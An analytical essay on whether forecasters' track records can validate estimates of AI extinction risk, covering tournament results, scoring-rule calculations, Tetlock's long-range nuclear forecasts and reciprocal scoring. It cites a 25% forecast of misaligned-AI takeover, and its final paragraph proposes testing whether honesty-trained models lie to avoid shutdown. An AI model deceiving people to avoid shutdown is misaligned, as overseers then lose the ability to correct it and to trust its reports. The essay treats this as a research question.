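By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could compare participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Knowing which forecasters had been most accurate would therefore not have helped anyone decide whether to raise or lower their own estimate of extinction risk.

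This is weak evidence that skill makes no difference. With all 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.15 to 0.15. Also, 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, which pushes any measured correlation towards zero. More questions can be scored in 2030, when the institute can test whether people who are accurate over five to eight years have distinctive views about extinction.

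Other skilled forecasters disagree with the tournament's superforecasters. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first, according to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. That is about 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. People might survive a takeover, so the two estimates measure different things, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. An organiser can therefore get a high or low estimate by choosing which skilled forecasters to invite.

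### How many questions would expose an exaggerated risk

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring forecasts barely detects exaggerated tail risks (risks of very unlikely and very harmful events). They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

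The numbers are this large because F and G forecast different events, and one of them may get an easier set. This luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. A tournament can avoid the problem by giving everyone the same questions. F and G then get identical scores on every question where the true probability is at least 1%, so those questions add no noise. The following calculation for shared questions is our own.

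Let *q* be G's minimum of 0.01, and let *p* be the true probability of an event below that minimum. If the event doesn't happen, F's log score is better than G's by about *q* − *p*. If it happens, F's score is worse by ln(*q*/*p*). F's expected advantage on the question is therefore about

*q* − *p* − *p* ln(*q*/*p*).

This averages *q*/4 over all values of *p* from 0 to *q*. Only a share *q* of all questions have true probabilities this low, so F's average advantage over the whole set is *q*²/4, or 0.000025 per question. The variance of the difference also averages about *q*²/4, and almost all of it comes from the rare events that happen.

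After *N* questions, F's expected lead is *Nq*²/4, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the same quantity. If the lead followed a normal distribution, F would have a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead reached 1.645 standard deviations. This gives

*N* = 4 × 1.645²/*q*² ≈ 108,000.

The true figure is somewhat higher, because the result depends on a handful of rare events and its distribution is skewed. F gains a total of about λ = *Nq*²/2 from events that don't happen, and λ is also the expected number of events with probabilities below 1% that do happen. For each of those, F loses an amount that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one half. A Poisson variable counts how many of a large number of unlikely events occur. F's chance of being ahead equals the chance that a Poisson variable with mean 2λ is at least as large as an independent one with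 mean λ. This chance reaches 95% when λ is about 6.8, which corresponds to an *N* of about 137,000.

In a set of 140,000 questions, about 1,400 would have a true probability below 1%, and about seven of those events would happen. F would gain about 7 points from the events that didn't happen and lose about 3.5 from those that did. G would do better than F only if unusually many of the events happened, or if those that happened were unusually improbable.

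For the Brier score, F's average advantage is *q*³/3 and the variance is *q*⁴/3. A similar correction for skewness gives about 100,000 questions. The table also includes Narayanan and Kapoor's original set-up with the constant factors that their estimate leaves out:

| Questions | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster, original estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
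| Different for each forecaster, with constants | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Shared, probabilities from 0 to 1 | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| Shared, all probabilities below 1% | 1,400 | 1,000 |

A tournament with 1,000 to 1,400 questions about rare events could detect this kind of exaggeration, although Narayanan and Kapoor call it "simply empirically undetectable". Researchers have already analysed a similar number of ordinary questions from Metaculus. In the tournament, forecasters could estimate the chance that a particular bank will fail this month or that a particular government will fall this week. The questions would have to be largely independent, because a single financial crisis could determine the answers to hundreds of questions about banks at once.

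Telling the tournament's two medians apart would take even fewer questions. Suppose one person gives a 3% chance to each of a series of similar, independent events, another gives 0.38%, and one of them is right. After about 300 events, the log score would favour the right person with at least 95% probability. But for extinction, there are no similar events to score. A tournament could show that someone exaggerates the risk of bank failures, but concluding that they also exaggerate the risk from AI would take a further argument.

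Underestimates can also go unnoticed. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* imagines a world with a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic or other large catastrophe. Until one happens, a forecaster who correctly says 2% every year will have a worse record than one who says almost zero. There is an 82% chance that no catastrophe happens in the first ten years. If the second forecaster says 0.1% every year, they lose about 3 points of log score relative to the first when a catastrophe happens, which is as much as they would gain in 156 years without one.

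Narayanan and Kapoor also think the log score encourages forecasters who are unsure of a risk to report the high end of their range, because it penalizes underestimates so heavily. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an event is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. They get the best expected log score by reporting the mean, about 3.4%, although the median is 0.1%. The mean is their actual probability for the event, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk. But the example does show that a single doubtful possibility, here the 10% figure, can account for nearly all of an estimate.

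### Why skill may not carry over

Good short-term forecasters learn from frequent feedback, and some of what they learn may be wrong for longer-term questions. Sempere gives the example of expecting things to change more slowly than people think. This habit works well for questions about next month, but it could be a serious mistake for questions about the next 50 years. Forecasters may not know which habits their success depends on.

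There is little evidence on how accurately people forecast events decades ahead. In 2015, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitical or economic events ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky guess. He later found a partial exception in his own old data. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions included whether particular countries would openly become nuclear powers and whether national borders would change.

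Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than well-educated generalists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a forecast that used the true base rate for each period, which nobody could have known at the time. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. On borders, the specialists had no advantage, with an average score of 0.097, slightly worse than the generalists' 0.092.

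Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly, and likely proliferators are easier to list than things AI might do. The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. It shows that some people can predict some things 25 years ahead. But expertise helped with only one of the two subjects, so it is risky to assume that forecasting skill will carry over from elections or benchmark scores to extinction.

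The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is much closer to the problem of forecasting an AI catastrophe:

| Years ahead | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used one in the first 25 years, so the specialists, who put the risk at 11%, have a better record so far than the others, who put it at 18%. But their record doesn't help narrow the estimates for 50 and 100 years, because the two groups almost agree about those. They may agree partly because the others underestimated how risk accumulates. At a constant yearly risk, 11% over 25 years implies about 37% over a century, close to what the specialists said. The others' 18% implies about 55%, but they gave only 42%.

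The specialists' lead also depends on how history happened to turn out. Their average log score on the 10- and 25-year questions was 0.09, against 0.21 for the others (lower is better). If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored 3.21 and the others 2.63, making the specialists look worse. Nobody can tell how close that came to happening. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear attack would have been 28%.

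Estimates for the distant future depended strongly on people's theories. Those who considered nuclear deterrence fragile gave much higher estimates for the next century (a correlation of 0.77). A good forecasting record on proliferation provides little evidence about whether deterrence is fragile, just as one on AI benchmarks provides little evidence about whether a superintelligence would want to harm people.

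### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Researchers can't wait until 2100 to pay forecasters, so they have looked for another way to reward careful work. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn more the closer their answers are to other forecasters' answers. For example, an organiser might ask two teams for the chance of a nuclear war by 2100 and pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other team's median. Someone who concludes that the chance is 2%, and expects the other team to study the question carefully, should answer 2%, because careful people with the same evidence will probably reach a similar figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice that people can converge on without communicating.

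Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, a proper scoring rule based on the real outcome, or a control group. The first two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than the control group. This is good evidence that the method makes people try hard when evidence is available, but it doesn't show that trying hard produces accurate estimates of extinction risk.

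Narayanan and Kapoor argue that two assumptions behind reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's estimates, probably fail for extinction. The first is that more effort brings a forecaster closer to the truth, which is only possible if there is useful evidence to find. The second is that looking for the truth is the easiest way for forecasters to predict one another. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-term questions and then published the medians, so future participants can start from those. If everyone privately believes the risk is 1% but expects the others to repeat a published 3%, everyone scores best by answering 3%. The estimates would then agree more closely without becoming more accurate.

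The method can also favour one side for reasons unrelated to the truth. Someone who assumes that others share their view will score badly if that view is unusual, whether or not it is correct. In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, so this result may not support the lower estimates.

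Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who support the method, accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that it may improve forecasts only slightly, and only for the next one to five years. They argue that even this could save a very large number of lives in expectation. That is plausible for risks that people can reduce within a few years, such as weak safeguards on a model already in use.

### What a good record supports

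A good record is a reason to trust a forecaster on similar questions over similar periods. Someone who has predicted AI companies' revenue well for several years is worth listening to about next year's revenue, and perhaps about investment in data centres. In the 25-year study, the specialists who did better over five years stayed ahead over 25, but their forecasts were all on the same subject.

A forecaster's record can also reveal a bias that affects their catastrophe estimate indirectly. Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, and the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. An expert who accepts both figures but has repeatedly underestimated progress should give more weight to the 10% and less to the 2%, although their record can't show whether either figure is right.

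To test the theories behind extinction estimates, the opposing sides need to agree in advance on early indicators, which are nearer events that one side considers more likely than the other does. Tetlock and colleagues propose that opponents first learn to state each other's arguments to the other side's satisfaction. They then design a test together and say beforehand how far each result would change their minds, and outside reviewers judge whether they keep their word. The sides take turns nominating questions they expect the other to get wrong, so that neither can choose only easy ones.

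Suppose one side gives an event a 50% chance and the other gives it 10%. If it happens, an observer should multiply the odds that the first side is right by five. If the two sides instead give 60% and 50%, the observer should multiply the odds by only 1.2. Nine independent events like this would all have to happen to have about the same effect.

Such indicators have been hard to find. The tournament's organisers compared the participants who were most and least worried about AI on 45 shorter-term questions and found little disagreement, so scoring those questions would do little to show which group is right about extinction. The institute's 2026 survey had a similar result for a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, so such an event would not support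 the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk.

The tournament's question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists separates experts from superforecasters more clearly. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If he does, the odds should shift ninefold towards the experts, but if he doesn't, they should shift only about 9% towards the superforecasters. The answer also depends on Bostrom's judgement, and it concerns whether AGI exists rather than whether it is dangerous. A better indicator would measure something closer to the dispute about danger, such as whether models trained to be honest in ordinary work remain honest when lying would help them avoid being shut down. Both sides would have to give their probabilities before anyone ran the test.
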